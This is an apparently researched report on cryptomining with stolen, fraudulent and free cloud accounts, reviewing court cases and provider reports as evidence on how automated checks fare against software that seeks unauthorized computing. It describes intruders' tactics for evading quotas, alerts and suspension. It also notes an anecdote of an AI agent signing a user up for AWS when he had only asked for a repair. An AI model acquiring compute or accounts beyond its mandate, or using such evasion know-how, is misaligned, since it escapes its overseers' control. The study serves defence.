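# Cryptomining on Hijacked and Free Cloud Accounts as Evidence on Unauthorized Computing

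## How cloud computing is rented, stolen and guarded

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over the internet. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure run data centers, and customers pay for the computer time they use. The usual unit is the instance, a virtual server that runs on a share of a physical machine but works like a separate computer for the customer. Most customers pay at the end of the month for what they have already used.

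That order of events has attracted people who never mean to pay. For more than a decade they have used cloud instances for cryptomining, which means running computations that earn units of a cryptocurrency. One of them, Charles Parks of Nebraska, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2024. Providers have too many customers for an employee to look at every request, so they rely mostly on automated gatekeeping to keep such people out. In automated gatekeeping, software checks who may open an account, how much the account may run and what it may run, without a human deciding each case. What can we learn from the miners' record about automated gatekeeping against software that tries to obtain computing power?

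### From sign-up to a running machine

To open an ordinary AWS account, a customer enters contact details and a payment method, confirms a billing address, types in a code received by phone and sometimes solves a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. AWS says activation usually takes minutes but can take up to 24 hours. On its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service, AWS blocks sign-up until the customer has added a valid payment method, and an automated system does the phone check.

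Since September 2026, AWS has also offered a simpler way to sign up, so far to a limited number of customers. Newcomers can sign in with an existing GitHub or Google account, and most don't have to provide a payment card. They get up to $200 of credit and up to six months to spend it.

The account holder then has credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program act as the account holder. Many customers use their own software to request instances rather than requesting them by hand. The provider's software checks that the credential is valid and has the right permissions, but it cannot determine for certain who is using it.

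Each account also has a quota, which limits how much it may run before it must ask for more. According to *Amazon EC2 service quotas*, which covers AWS's service for renting instances, each account has a default quota in each region, though new or little-used accounts may start lower. A request for instances that would exceed the quota fails. A request within it normally succeeds in seconds, and no employee sees it.

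Customers who need a higher quota can request one. According to AWS's *Requesting a quota increase*, software usually approves small increases, while large ones go to support staff, who can refuse them or grant only part. Customers can also turn on a feature that requests increases automatically when usage nears the limit. AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* says this automatic process may be stricter than a manual request because it uses predefined criteria, while support engineers can consider context.

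### Why miners want somebody else's machine

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records payments in a public ledger made up of blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block, without a bank deciding which one may do so. Each miner puts an arbitrary number into its proposed block and runs the block through a hash function, a calculation whose result nobody can predict without doing it. A miner whose result meets the network's target adds its block and receives new coins and the transaction fees. Otherwise, it changes the number and tries again.

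Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*, a survey of research on the subject, that a miner's chance of success is directly proportional to its computing power. A miner that makes *h* tries per second in a network making *H* can expect the fraction *h/H* of all rewards. The work has no deadline and no customers, and it can be split across any number of machines, so almost any idle processor can earn something, even if it is available for only an hour. Specialized chips have made ordinary processors nearly worthless for mining Bitcoin, but the designers of Monero, another cryptocurrency, chose a calculation that favors ordinary processors. Monero also hides who paid whom. Tekiner and colleagues name both features as reasons attackers like it.

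Mining can bring in income without making a profit. Each new miner reduces the others' share of the income, so miners with cheap electricity and efficient hardware tend to push income down toward their own costs. A cloud provider's list price has to cover electricity plus the machine, the building, the staff and a margin. Suppose an instance costs $1 an hour and mines 10 cents' worth of cryptocurrency in that time. Its cost ratio, the price of the computing taken divided by the value of the cryptocurrency mined with it, is 10. A paying customer loses 90 cents an hour, while someone who doesn't pay gains 10 cents an hour for each instance they run.

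This is the economic basis of cryptojacking, cryptomining on computing resources that the miner has no right to use. Because mining at list prices loses money, a provider that sees a customer doing it can suspect that the customer either has miscalculated or is spending someone else's money.

### Three routes to unpaid computing

A hijacked account is a real customer's cloud account that someone else uses through stolen credentials. The provider bills the customer for this usage, and the customer owes the charges unless the provider agrees to waive them.

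Other miners open their own accounts, using an invented company, another person's details or a stolen card. Such an account looks like any new customer's until the invoice goes unpaid, leaving the provider with the loss. If the card was stolen, its owner may see the charge first, but the provider usually bears the cost if the owner disputes it successfully.

Free-tier abuse, or freejacking, means opening many free or trial accounts to collect computing time that the provider gives away. A Google Cloud trial comes with $300 of credit for 90 days, and the customer is not billed for anything in it. Google limits each trial to eight processor cores at once, so a miner wants dozens of trials. Miners can also get free computing time from continuous integration (CI) services, which automatically compile and test programmers' code on the provider's machines. Google's service gives away 2,500 minutes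 a month. The provider bears the whole cost of free-tier abuse, and since no invoice goes unpaid, the loss may be hard to spot in its financial records. Google allows each customer one trial, but it can enforce that rule only if it recognizes people who come back under another name.

### Who guards what

Cloud providers share responsibility for security with their customers. Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines into instances. The customer handles security "in" the cloud. A customer who rents an instance looks after its operating system, programs and firewall settings, and decides who has permission to do what in the account.

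Stolen credentials fall on the customer's side of that line. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began in November 2025. The intruder had valid credentials and exploited no flaw in AWS's services, so AWS placed the activity in the customer's domain and recommended steps customers could take. This is arguably too convenient for the provider, which sees patterns across thousands of accounts that no single customer can. In this campaign, AWS's engineers recognized the intruder because the same techniques appeared in several accounts.

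The provider has six points at which it can stop unwanted use, and the division of duties decides who has to act at each.

| Check | Who or what decides | Who switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Software, which may ask some applicants for more proof | Provider |
| Payment check | Software, usually through a small temporary hold on the card | Provider |
| Quota | Software refuses requests over the limit and grants small increases; staff decide on large ones | Provider |
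| Monitoring of the running workload | Software raises the alert; a person often judges it | Partly the provider, largely the customer |
| Billing alarm or spend limit | Software sends a warning or pauses the project | Customer |
| Suspension | Software for a failed payment or an expired trial; often staff for suspected abuse | Provider |

Google Cloud checks a trial customer's card by placing a hold of at most $1 on it. When AWS asks a new customer for a card, it holds $1 for three to five days. These holds confirm that the card works at the time, but not that the person entering it owns it or that a bill for thousands of dollars will go through the next month.

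Quotas are cruder and more dependable, because they cap the loss no matter who the user is. Google's trial accounts cannot add graphics processors or request a higher quota, and software can enforce both limits. The trial terms also forbid cryptomining, but this rule is a much weaker barrier by itself, because it cannot be enforced until a person or a program notices the miner.

Mining is hard to notice. A miner uses the processor and sends back small results, and Tekiner and colleagues observe that malware detectors commonly mistake it for a demanding but legitimate program. GuardDuty, AWS's monitoring service, checks for connections to mining networks and unusual account activity. Customers have to enable it, and monitoring the programs inside an instance requires a further option.

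Billing alarms are slower still. AWS typically updates its budget figures every 8 to 12 hours, so a miner that starts just after an update can run for that long before the figures change. Even then, the alarm only sends a message. In *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the programmer Willison (2026) argues for limits that cut a service off, and complains that when an email alert arrives at midnight, the spending continues while the customer sleeps.

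AWS and Google have begun to offer hard spending limits, but not for every account or service. An AWS spend limit pauses a project when its costs reach a ceiling the customer has chosen, after warnings at 50, 75 and 90 percent. Customers must be on the paid plan and set the limit themselves, and according to AWS's *Compare sign-up options*, it is available only to accounts created through the new, lighter sign-up. Nambi (2026), a product manager at Google, announced that company's version in July. It covers four services, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, and ordinary instances are not among them. A company with a long-established account and a fleet of ordinary instances is about the best target for a hijacker, yet it has alarms but no ready-made cut-off at either provider.

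A program can easily handle suspensions for billing problems. Google Cloud lists two common causes of a suspended billing account, an invalid payment method and an expired trial. Suspending an account for suspected abuse takes more judgment, because a mistake can take a working business offline.

Which of these checks a miner meets depends on the route. A hijacker skips the sign-up and payment checks, which the real customer has already passed, and inherits that customer's quota. After that, much depends on which optional alarms the customer has switched on. Someone who opens an account under a false name faces the sign-up and payment checks and may start with a small quota, but he controls the optional alarms and can leave them off. A free-tier abuser also faces low fixed limits and gets around them by opening many accounts, so the provider has to recognize that the accounts belong to one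 person. Free-tier abuse is therefore a cleaner test of the provider than account hijacking, where the evidence partly reflects customers' carelessness.

### Four intervals

Reports of cloud abuse give many times, which often measure different things. In an invented case, an intruder signs in to a company's account with a stolen key at 02:00 on a Monday. At 02:10 the first miner is working. At 03:00 monitoring software sends a warning to a mailbox that nobody reads. At 16:00 an employee looks into an odd billing alert and realizes that somebody is mining. At 17:30 the provider suspends the account and the last miner stops. At 09:30 on Tuesday the same intruder starts using a new account.

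The time to mining, from the intruder's first access to the first working miner, is ten minutes. The detection lag, from the start of unauthorized use to the first alert that someone recognizes as abuse, is 14 hours. The 03:00 warning does not count because nobody recognized it as abuse. The containment time, from the recognized alert to the end of the unauthorized use, is an hour and a half. The return time, from the account's suspension to the same person's use of a new account, is 16 hours.

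If the intruder ran 50 instances at $1 an hour from 02:10 on, the bill comes to about $770. It would have been about $40 lower if he had needed a full hour to get started, and under $120 in total if someone had read the 03:00 warning and taken the same hour and a half to shut him out.

The time to mining is still the figure that makes headlines. In the November 2025 campaign, AWS found miners running within ten minutes of the intruder's first access. That figure reflects how quickly software grants instances and how well the intruder had prepared. It does not measure how quickly anyone noticed, and would be the same whether an alert went off a minute later or the customer found out from the monthly invoice. AWS wrote that it alerted customers quickly, but did not give a time.

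### Software as the customer

So far a person has been behind every request, even when a script sent it, but this is changing in legitimate cloud use. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) describes a demonstration by Rohini Gaonkar, who works at AWS, in which a coding agent (an AI program that writes and runs software) opened a new AWS account after a single prompt. AWS's software gave temporary credentials directly to the agent, which could then begin deploying. Nobody had to enter a payment card before upgrading to the paid plan, and the spend limit was optional. Gaonkar had asked for the account, but *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) includes an anecdote in which an agent signed a user up for AWS when he had asked only for a repair to his machine.

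Neither agent was stealing anything. But a program that tried to get computing power without permission would face the same sign-up pages, quotas and monitoring that miners have faced for years. It is therefore useful to know, for each group of miners, which check finally stopped them, how long that took, and how soon they returned.

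## Prosecuted cases: what court and police records show

Criminal cases give the fullest public accounts of individual miners, because police and prosecutors can get bank records, account histories and seized computers that outsiders never see. Some of the resulting documents are stronger evidence than others. An indictment, the formal accusation in a serious US federal case, sets out what prosecutors think they can prove. A guilty plea establishes that the defendant committed the offense he pleads to, though not necessarily every detail prosecutors alleged. A police announcement of an arrest is weaker evidence than either, since no court has tested it. Three of the five cases here led to guilty pleas, and the other two, both Ukrainian, rest on police announcements made at the time of the arrests.

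### Ho Jun Jia: a stolen name with good credit

In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean in his twenties, forged US driving licenses and offered them on a dark web forum. In return, the forum's owner gave him the names, addresses and credit card details of 70 people, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Star. One was Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, the maker of the computer game League of Legends. Ho took over Merrill's online American Express account and used Merrill's details to open an account at AWS.

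Ho got past the sign-up and payment checks because the name and card he used were real, and the card belonged to someone who could plausibly run up a very large bill. Between November 2017 and January 2018, he used the card at least 40 times to buy about $5.2 million of computing from AWS. He also got roughly $250,000 worth from Google Cloud.

By March 2018, Ho had mined 1,468 units of Ether, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files*. Ether is a cryptocurrency that people could mine with graphics processors until its network ended mining in 2022. Ho sold 203 units for about 350,000 Singapore dollars and spent the money on online gambling and personal expenses.

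US prosecutors charged Ho before Singapore's did. In October 2019 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, announced 14 counts against him in *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power*. Prosecutors alleged that he tricked providers into granting him higher privileges, more computing power and deferred billing, and that he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume. They also alleged that the game developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. AWS invoices presumably look normal to people who work for the head of an online games company, which made Merrill useful to impersonate. No US court has ruled on these claims, but Ho's conviction in Singapore covers much of the same conduct. According to The Star's report of the sentencing there, he persuaded AWS to keep serving him after he had failed to pay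 a bill for $1.8 million.

AWS also suspended its account over an unpaid bill, in January 2018, after repeated emails to "Merrill" about payment had failed. Neither the police nor the US prosecutors mention a technical alert, or anyone at AWS noticing that one of its largest users was mining. The mining continued after the suspension, until March according to the police and February according to the US indictment. Ho presumably carried on at Google or another provider, though neither authority says where. He also tried AWS again under the name of another man, Harold Borland, and got $21 worth of computing. AWS may have recognized him and shut him out, which would be the quickest success by any provider in these cases, or he may have given up.

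Singapore's police started investigating in March 2019 and arrested Ho that September. In 2022 he pleaded guilty to 12 charges, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in jail. The charges included drug consumption as well as cheating and unauthorized access to computer material, so the sentence was not for the mining alone. Merrill got his money back, but the judge noted that Ho had not repaid anyone.

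### Charles Parks: an online school with no students

Parks, the Nebraskan who pleaded guilty in 2024, opened numerous accounts from January to August 2021 under various names, companies and email addresses, some of them belonging to his own businesses, such as MultiMillionaire LLC. He took more than $3.5 million of computing from two providers and mined nearly $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero. Prosecutors did not name the providers. DCD, a trade publication about data centers, quotes the indictment's descriptions of a Seattle company that lost $2.5 million and a company in Redmond, Washington, that lost more than $969,000, and concludes that they were probably AWS and Microsoft.

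Parks needed more computing than a new account's quota would have allowed. He told one provider that he was building a global online training company and wanted to serve 10,000 students at once, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*. He had no such company and no students. The extra service he obtained included graphics processors, according to SecurityWeek's *Cryptojacker Arrested, Charged for Defrauding Cloud Providers of $3.5 Million*. Prosecutors also wrote in their first announcement, *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024), that the providers let him defer his bills.

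The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, and he deflected. Reddick reported in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking* that he had five accounts at one provider. Twice, he allegedly began using a new account within a day of a suspension for "nonpayment and fraudulent activity". If he used the five accounts one after another for the whole eight months, each lasted about seven weeks on average, or longer if they overlapped, as they may well have.

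Parks's return within a day of being suspended is the most useful number in any of these cases, but it is still only an allegation. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud alone, and prosecutors did not repeat the detail when they announced the plea and the sentence. The allegation is easy to believe because the provider's own logs would show both dates. It is harder to know which check failed. If Parks signed up again after the suspension, the sign-up check failed to catch a customer the provider had just removed. If he already had a spare account, the sign-up check had failed earlier, and the provider then suspended one account without finding his others.

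In a September 2022 video, Parks said that he had spent the first ten days of the previous year writing a "crypto script" that he could use at scale, and then didn't work for the rest of the year. He was promoting himself as a crypto influencer at the time and may have exaggerated, but his account fits the rest of the case. Once the script existed, starting more miners took little effort, though Parks still had to open accounts and answer the providers' questions himself.

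Police arrested Parks in April 2024. That December he pleaded guilty to wire fraud, as prosecutors announced in *Nebraska Man Pleads Guilty in Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Case*. The plea leaves the money-laundering charges unproven. In August 2025 Judge Eric Komitee sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz he had bought with the proceeds. The judge postponed deciding how much restitution Parks must pay the providers.

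### Joshua Armbrust: a former employee

Joshua Armbrust of Minnesota used a hijacked account and much less computing. He resigned from Digital River, an e-commerce and payment company, in February 2020. Ten months later he began accessing its AWS account from outside to mine Ether, and he continued until May 2021. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Minnesota, put the company's cost at more than $45,000 and his income at more than $7,000 (*Northern Minnesota Man Indicted for “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, 2024).

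Prosecutors did not explain how he got in or how the company found out. The obvious guess is that Digital River never canceled a credential he had used at work, which would be the customer's failure under AWS's division of duties. Over six months, $45,000 is about $250 a day, or roughly the price of running ten $1-an-hour instances around the clock. A payment company with a large cloud bill could overlook that for a long time.

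Armbrust sent the proceeds to accounts in his own name at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and from there to his bank. In the spring of 2025 he pleaded guilty to one count of computer fraud, according to *Minnesota Man Pleads Guilty in “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025), with sentencing to follow.

### Two arrests in Ukraine

On January 9, 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man in Mykolaiv. They say he had been active since 2021, used password-guessing software to break into more than 1,500 accounts, and created more than a million virtual computers to run his miners. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine* puts his alleged income at more than $2 million, while OCCRP's *Ukrainian Police Arrest Cryptojacking Hacker* (2024) puts it at nearly $2 million over two years. The accounts belonged to a subsidiary of one of the world's largest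 e-commerce companies, according to The Record, a computer security news site. The police did not name the company.

The income works out at about $2 for each of the million machines, so most of them must have been small or short-lived. The suspect may have chosen to work that way, or the provider may have kept shutting his machines down while he kept making new ones. These explanations have opposite implications for how well the provider's monitoring worked, and the police figures are consistent with both.

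The case began in January 2023, when the provider contacted Europol, the European Union's police agency. Cyber Daily's *Prolific cryptojacker who made more than US$2m arrested in Ukraine* (2024) reports that the provider was concerned about the amount of activity on several compromised accounts. The arrest came a year later, after "months of intensive collaboration", according to officials quoted by The Hacker News (2024). A provider can close an account without the police, however, so the year between report and arrest is little evidence of how long the mining went on. There is also no verdict to check the claims against, and the case is hard to follow without the suspect's name. According to Vumetric's *Secret multimillion-dollar cryptojacker snared by Ukrainian police* (2024), Europol told the technology site The Register that the suspect's identity was under judicial secrecy in Ukraine.

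The second suspect had allegedly been active since 2018, much longer than the first. Ukrainian police announced in June 2025 that they had arrested the 35-year-old man, who allegedly broke into more than 5,000 customer accounts at international hosting companies, which rent out servers for websites and other online services. According to ThaiCERT's *Ukrainian Authorities Arrest Hacker for Hijacking Over 5,000 Hosting Accounts* (2025), he ran miners on virtual machines at these companies, caused an estimated $4.5 million of damage and moved from region to region to avoid detection. Police seized mining scripts, cryptocurrency wallets and stolen email credentials. He faces up to 15 years in prison if convicted.

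The damage comes to about $900 per account over as much as seven years. This figure isn't comparable to the $2 million in the earlier case, because it estimates the victims' losses, while the $2 million is the suspect's earnings. In both cases, though, the amount per account was small. A hosting customer who pays a few hundred dollars too much may dispute the bill or change a password without anyone connecting the incident to thousands of others.

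### What the cases reveal about timing

Every case has a start date, but not all have an end date. These dates are weak evidence of how quickly anyone reacted.

| Case | Reported period of mining | Time to mining | Detection lag | Containment time | Return time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho (guilty plea) | November 2017 to March 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but he went on mining after AWS suspended him |
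| Parks (guilty plea) | January to August 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within a day, twice (alleged) |
| Armbrust (guilty plea) | December 2020 to May 2021 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2024 arrest (allegations) | From 2021 | Unknown | At most about two years, counted from the first account | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukraine, 2025 arrest (allegations) | From 2018 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

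Only one of the twenty entries for the four intervals has a figure, and it comes from an indictment. Prosecutors have little reason to supply the others. To convict Parks of wire fraud, they had to prove that he lied to get something of value, and the charge did not depend on when an alarm went off.

The length of a scheme is not a reliable measure of its detection lag. One provider caught and suspended Parks at least twice during his eight months. The first Ukrainian suspect could have lost each of his 1,500 accounts within a day of breaking in and still kept mining for years by finding new ones, or the accounts could have mined undisturbed for months. AWS may have suspended Ho because "Merrill" owed money, before anyone there understood that he was a thief. In that case, the unauthorized use of that account ended before the detection lag did.

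Over the longest period the dates allow, Ho used an average of about $56,000 of AWS computing a day, Parks about $14,000 across his two providers, and Armbrust about $250. Ho's main account lasted three months at most, while Armbrust had up to six. This is what one would expect if people notice large bills sooner than mining, though three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

### Whether human approval would have stopped them

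Ho and Parks are poor examples for the argument that a person, rather than software, should approve every large request for computing. Each needed far more than a new customer normally gets, and each obtained it by asking. US prosecutors accuse Ho of "social engineering", which means manipulating people to get past a security measure. Prosecutors did not say who at the providers approved the increases in either case, and software can grant small ones. But a story about 10,000 students helps only if a person reads it, and continuing to serve a customer who has failed to pay $1.8 million looks like a person's decision.

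In Ho's case, AWS's discretion over unpaid accounts seems to have increased the loss. If AWS had cut off every customer with an overdue bill, it would have stopped him at the $1.8 million invoice and saved up to $3.4 million of the $5.2 million. But that rule would also cut off honest customers whose cards had expired or whose invoices had been lost, and switching off a hospital's servers over a late payment could do serious harm. Providers have good reasons to defer billing, and the two men exploited the practice.

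Human review can fairly be defended on the grounds that inquiries from staff helped expose both men. AWS kept emailing "Merrill" until it gave up on him. Parks's providers asked about his usage as well as his debts, and the stated grounds for his suspensions included fraud, so someone had apparently looked beyond the unpaid invoice. On this view, people were right to be involved, but they asked their questions too late and accepted the answers too easily.

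The evidence only partly supports that reply. Parks put off the questions for a time, but he and Ho could not put off their unpaid bills indefinitely, and a billing program can detect an unpaid bill without human help. Even the emails to "Merrill" might have been automatic reminders. Neither case clearly shows an employee spotting fraud that software would have missed.

The value of an approval step may depend on what the employee checks. Ho and Parks were approved because the providers relied on what the applicants told them, through contact details the applicants had supplied. Calling Merrill through Riot Games would probably have ended Ho's impersonation immediately, and asking to see the online school's registration or enrollment figures would at least have forced Parks to forge something. AWS could easily have afforded an hour of an employee's time to check one of its largest users,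 but doing so for every small customer would be too expensive.

Even strict approval of quota increases does not stop a miner who stays within the existing quota. Nothing in the charges suggests that Armbrust requested an increase, and he may have stayed within the quota Digital River already had. The first Ukrainian suspect mined only about $1,300 worth of cryptocurrency per hijacked account. To have an employee review usage on that scale, a provider would have to set the threshold so low that ordinary customers would often have to wait for approval.

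### Who ends up in court

The cases also can't show how often human approval works. If an employee in 2021 turned down another man with a made-up school, that man took nothing, and prosecutors had no reason to charge him. Ho's second attempt at AWS, a theft of $21, is a rare example of the kind of case that is missing. It would never have reached a judge by itself, and it is on record only because he had already taken millions.

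For a miner to appear in court, somebody has to notice the mining and report it, the police have to identify the suspect, and the suspect has to be within reach of a prosecutor who thinks the case is worth pursuing. Larger cases are more likely to get that far. Armbrust's case involved only $45,000, but he was a former employee of the victim, lived in the same state, and had sent the proceeds to accounts in his own name. The others were not very careful either. Singapore's police traced one of Ho's user names to his social media accounts, and Parks registered accounts through his own companies and then bragged on YouTube.

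This selection leaves out miners whom a provider stopped within the hour, which makes the checks look worse than they are. It also leaves out miners whom nobody noticed or identified, which makes the checks look better than they are. Suppose 1,000 people try to mine on accounts they have no right to use. If prosecutors charge three who mined for months, the court files could look the same whether the provider stopped 990 of the 1,000 in the first hour or stopped none of them for months. Cases like these can prove that something is possible, for example that a stranger using a stolen card can briefly become one of AWS's largest users, but they can't establish how common it is.

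The prosecuted cases also cover only some types of miner. Ho and Parks opened accounts under false pretenses, and the other three allegedly or admittedly used hijacked ones. None of the five faced charges for collecting free trials, where each account yields so little that a prosecutor would need thousands of them to reach a sum worth taking to court. The newest US case involves university supercomputers, whose owners don't sell computing to strangers the way a cloud provider does. *Canadian Extradited to US Over Cryptomining Hacks on University Supercomputers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Canada extradited a man to the United States over cryptojacking that he and another Canadian allegedly carried on for years. *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) names the two, who have only been accused so far, as Ryan Roach and Mathiew Stubbings.

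Prosecutions are slow as well. Parks stopped mining in August 2021, and police arrested him 32 months later. Armbrust stopped in May 2021 and first appeared before a judge in November 2024. The three guilty pleas are therefore evidence about the checks providers had in place between 2017 and 2021. AWS and its competitors may have tightened those checks since then, partly because of men like Ho and Parks, but court records would be among the last places to show any improvement.

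## Hijacked accounts: what cloud providers and security firms have observed

Cloud providers see much mining that never reaches a court. They hold records of sign-ins and instances, and they publish some of their findings within months, whereas the prosecutions took years. Security firms also publish cases. Together, these reports supply many of the speeds missing from the court files, mostly how fast intruders acted and rarely how fast defenders responded.

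### Google's 22 seconds

Google's *Threat Horizons* (2021), the first in a series of reports on attacks against cloud customers, examined 50 customer instances that intruders had recently broken into. The intruders used 86 percent of them for cryptomining, 10 percent to scan the internet for other vulnerable machines and 8 percent to attack other targets, with some instances serving several purposes. In 58 percent of the mining cases where Google could reconstruct the timeline, the intruder downloaded the mining software within 22 seconds of breaking in.

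Google concluded that scripts had installed the mining software and that a person would have almost no chance of stepping in to prevent it. It advised customers not to put vulnerable machines online, or to have software respond automatically. The break-ins also looked automated. The fastest came 30 minutes after a customer had put a vulnerable instance online, and 40 percent came within eight hours. Google took this as a sign that intruders routinely scan its whole range of internet addresses instead of targeting particular customers.

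The conclusion about scripts is hard to dispute. The one about people is right if the aim is to keep the miner off the machine, but the cost of mining grows with time. On an instance that costs $1 an hour, 22 seconds of mining costs about half a cent. If an employee shuts the machine down after an hour, the loss is a dollar, compared with about $720 after a month. Even a slow human response can therefore prevent much of the loss, which would not be true if the intruder had come to copy a customer database.

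The sample is also small. Eighty-six percent of the 50 machines is 43, and 58 percent of 43 is 25, so the 22-second figure describes at most 25 machines. It could describe fewer, because Google did not publish how many had a usable timeline, and 7 out of 12 would also give 58 percent. Google's announcement, *Illicit coin mining, ransomware, APTs target cloud users* (Mechler and Rosenblatt, 2021), used the word "sometimes". ITPro's *Google Cloud adds cryptomining protection following widespread exploitation* reported this as "nearly all cases".

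In most of these cases, intruders broke into individual instances rather than taking over whole accounts. They got into 48 percent of the instances through a weak or missing password or an unprotected programming interface, and into 26 percent through a flaw in third-party software. Leaked credentials accounted for only 4 percent, or two instances. Unless he finds further credentials on it, an intruder who breaks into one instance cannot order more, so he never runs into a quota. A thief with credentials for the whole account can request hundreds of new instances, which the provider's software must grant or refuse.

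### What Google has published since

Google's latest available figure for the share of intrusions aimed at cryptomining seems to be from the first half of 2024. In Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #10 Is Out!* (2024), the Google security adviser Anton Chuvakin quotes that summer's edition, which put the share at nearly 59 percent, down from 65 percent in the previous six months. The next edition's headline number was instead the 62 percent of incidents in which intruders moved on to other parts of the victim's cloud environment, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Issues Cloud Security Wake-Up Call as Threats Evolve* (2025). Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, contains no mining share.

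The 86 percent figure is a share of machines, while the 65 and 59 percent figures are shares of intrusions sorted by motive, so together they do not show a steady decline. Mining could also have grown while its share fell, if other kinds of intrusion grew faster.

Google Cloud breaks down what intruders wanted in the 2025 cases handled by Mandiant, its incident response business, across all the major cloud providers. They went after data in 73 percent of cases. In 5 percent they took over the victim's resources, but Google's examples are phishing pages and scam text messages, not mining. Mining is probably missing because companies call in Mandiant when they fear for their data, and few would do so over an unexpected cloud bill. Miners do appear elsewhere in the same report, among the first to exploit newly published software flaws.

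The newer reports also contain speeds, but each runs from a different starting point.

| Published time | Clock starts | Clock stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 22 seconds, in 58% of cases with a timeline | Break-in to one instance | Download of the miner | Google, 2021 |
| Within 10 minutes | First access to a customer's account | Miners running | AWS, November 2025 campaign |
| Under one hour | Creation of the instance | Arrival of a miner or other malicious program | Google Cloud, observations from 2025 |
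| About 48 hours | Publication of a flaw in software for building websites | Miners on victims' machines | Google Cloud, December 2025 |

Google's two figures for single instances are consistent, because intruders could find an instance after 50 minutes and infect it 22 seconds later. The hour therefore does not mean that miners have become slower. AWS's ten minutes is the only figure in the table that covers the full time until miners were working, and the only one that clearly concerns hijacked accounts.

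### The campaign of November 2025

AWS dates the start of that campaign to November 2, 2025. The intruder used stolen credentials with near-administrator permissions and ran scripts throughout. The scripts first looked up the account's quotas and checked what the credentials allowed. The intruder then ordered instances in groups. Customers normally use such groups to keep up with demand. They set a minimum and maximum number of instances, and AWS's software adjusts the number within that range. The intruder created 14 groups, each starting with 20 instances and allowed to grow to 999.

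That makes 280 instances at the start and a maximum of nearly 14,000. The maximum is what the intruder requested, and AWS did not publish how many instances ran. In most accounts the quota would have stopped the growth much earlier. The intruder seems to have expected this, because once the groups had taken what they could, the scripts launched more instances one by one to use up the rest of the quota. The quota limited the number of instances, but the intruder could look it up and use all of it. A company that had raised its quota for a busy season and never lowered it would have lost correspondingly more.

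At $1 an hour each, 280 instances cost $280 an hour, or between $2,240 and $3,360 in the 8 to 12 hours that AWS typically takes to update a customer's budget figures. The actual cost could have been much higher, since some of the groups requested machines with graphics processors or machine learning chips.

The intruder also slowed the clean-up by switching on an AWS setting that protects against accidental deletion for every instance. The owner had to switch it off before deleting anything, and AWS warns that the setting can also disrupt clean-up software. The intruder created an additional user in the victim's account, apparently to send phishing emails, and cancelling the stolen credential would not have removed that user.

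AWS's monitoring service, GuardDuty, flagged use of the credentials from an unusual network and location, requests that were unusual for the account, and connections to mining networks. A newer feature combined such signals into a single finding of critical severity. AWS's engineers connected the attacks on different accounts, and AWS alerted the customers. No customer could have made that connection alone, which is the best argument for having the provider monitor accounts.

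AWS launched the combined alert for instances at its re:Invent conference in early December 2025, a month after the campaign began. Customers hit in the first weeks presumably had to work from the separate findings. AWS called the combined detection "highly effective" but did not publish how long detection and containment took, the number of victims or the cost.

The number of times the miner was downloaded gives a rough clue to the size of the campaign. Besides instances, the intruder used containers, which are packaged programs that a customer can run without managing a server. The package with the miner was in a public software library, and AWS counted more than 100,000 downloads of it. In some attacks, the intruder set up more than 50 clusters of containers and requested ten copies of the miner at a time. If each attack caused about 500 downloads, there were around 200 attacks. This estimate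 is little better than a guess, because restarts and curious researchers add downloads without adding victims, and the count leaves out anyone who was hit only through ordinary instances.

### An alert is not a block

An alert tells someone that something may be wrong, while a block refuses a request or stops a program whether or not anyone is available to respond. GuardDuty's findings are alerts, and a quota that refuses the 281st instance is a block. In this campaign, AWS's software judged the sign-in suspicious, but the intruder still went on to get, or at least request, hundreds of instances. Nothing in AWS's description of the campaign suggests that its software refused any requests because of that suspicion.

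Customers had to turn on GuardDuty themselves, along with an extra option if they wanted the combined finding on containers. Someone then had to read the finding, believe it and delete the miners. AWS recommends connecting GuardDuty to tools that respond automatically, which would block some of the activity instead of only raising an alert, but customers have to set those up too. After its 2021 report, Google similarly launched a detector for miners on customers' instances, which ITPro described as an added layer in the premium version of a Google security product.

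Providers have a defensible reason to send an alert without shutting down the suspicious instances. Google Cloud warns that shutting down a production instance, one that serves real users, can do as much damage as the attack. An online shop that starts 300 instances on the morning of a sale looks much like a hijacker, and taking it offline by mistake could cost more than a night of mining. How often a detector would make that mistake depends on its false-positive rate, which laboratory tests can measure. The provider is also more clearly at fault for stopping a real business than for missing a miner, which it can blame on the customer's stolen password.

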